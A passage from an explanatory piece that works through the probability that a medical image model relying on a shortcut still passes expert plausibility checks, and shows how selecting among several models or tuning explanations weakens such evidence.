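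Soundness is different from reliability. Suppose 85% of sound models and 40% of shortcut models would be accurate enough at a new hospital. If a model is equally likely to be sound or to rely on a shortcut, it has a 62.5% chance of being accurate enough there. Passing the lenient check raises that chance to 67%, and passing the strict one raises it to 77%. In the original population, where the shortcut still works, passing either check may add no evidence of reliability beyond the test results.

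### Choosing a model because it looks plausible

These figures assume that the auditor checks one model that nobody chose for its plausible features. Suppose instead that developers train five models on the same data and submit one that passes. If the data contain a strong shortcut, all five may rely on it. When each has an independent 20% chance of passing the strict check anyway, the chance that at least one passes is

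1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%

If the data contain no shortcut and all five models are sound, at least one will almost certainly pass. Starting from even odds, the submitted model's pass therefore raises confidence to only 60%, the same as when a single model is tested and passes the lenient check. If all five models are tested with the lenient check, confidence stays close to 50%, because at least one of five shortcut models passes 99% of the time.

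Selection weakens the evidence less when the models don't share their faults. If each of the five independently has a 50% chance of being sound, a model chosen at random from those that pass still has an 82% chance. But if the hospital's auditor repeats the developers' check and mistakenly counts the result as new evidence, the calculated confidence rises to 95%, although nobody has learned anything more about the model.

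Developers can also adjust a model or its explanation until experts accept the features. Lakkaraju and Bastani did this deliberately when they gave law students explanations that left out race and gender. If every submitted model passes, passing is not evidence that a model is sound. Training a model to use accepted features may still make it more likely to be sound, but showing this requires a check the developers didn't train for, such as accuracy on new images in which the shortcut points to the wrong diagnosis.
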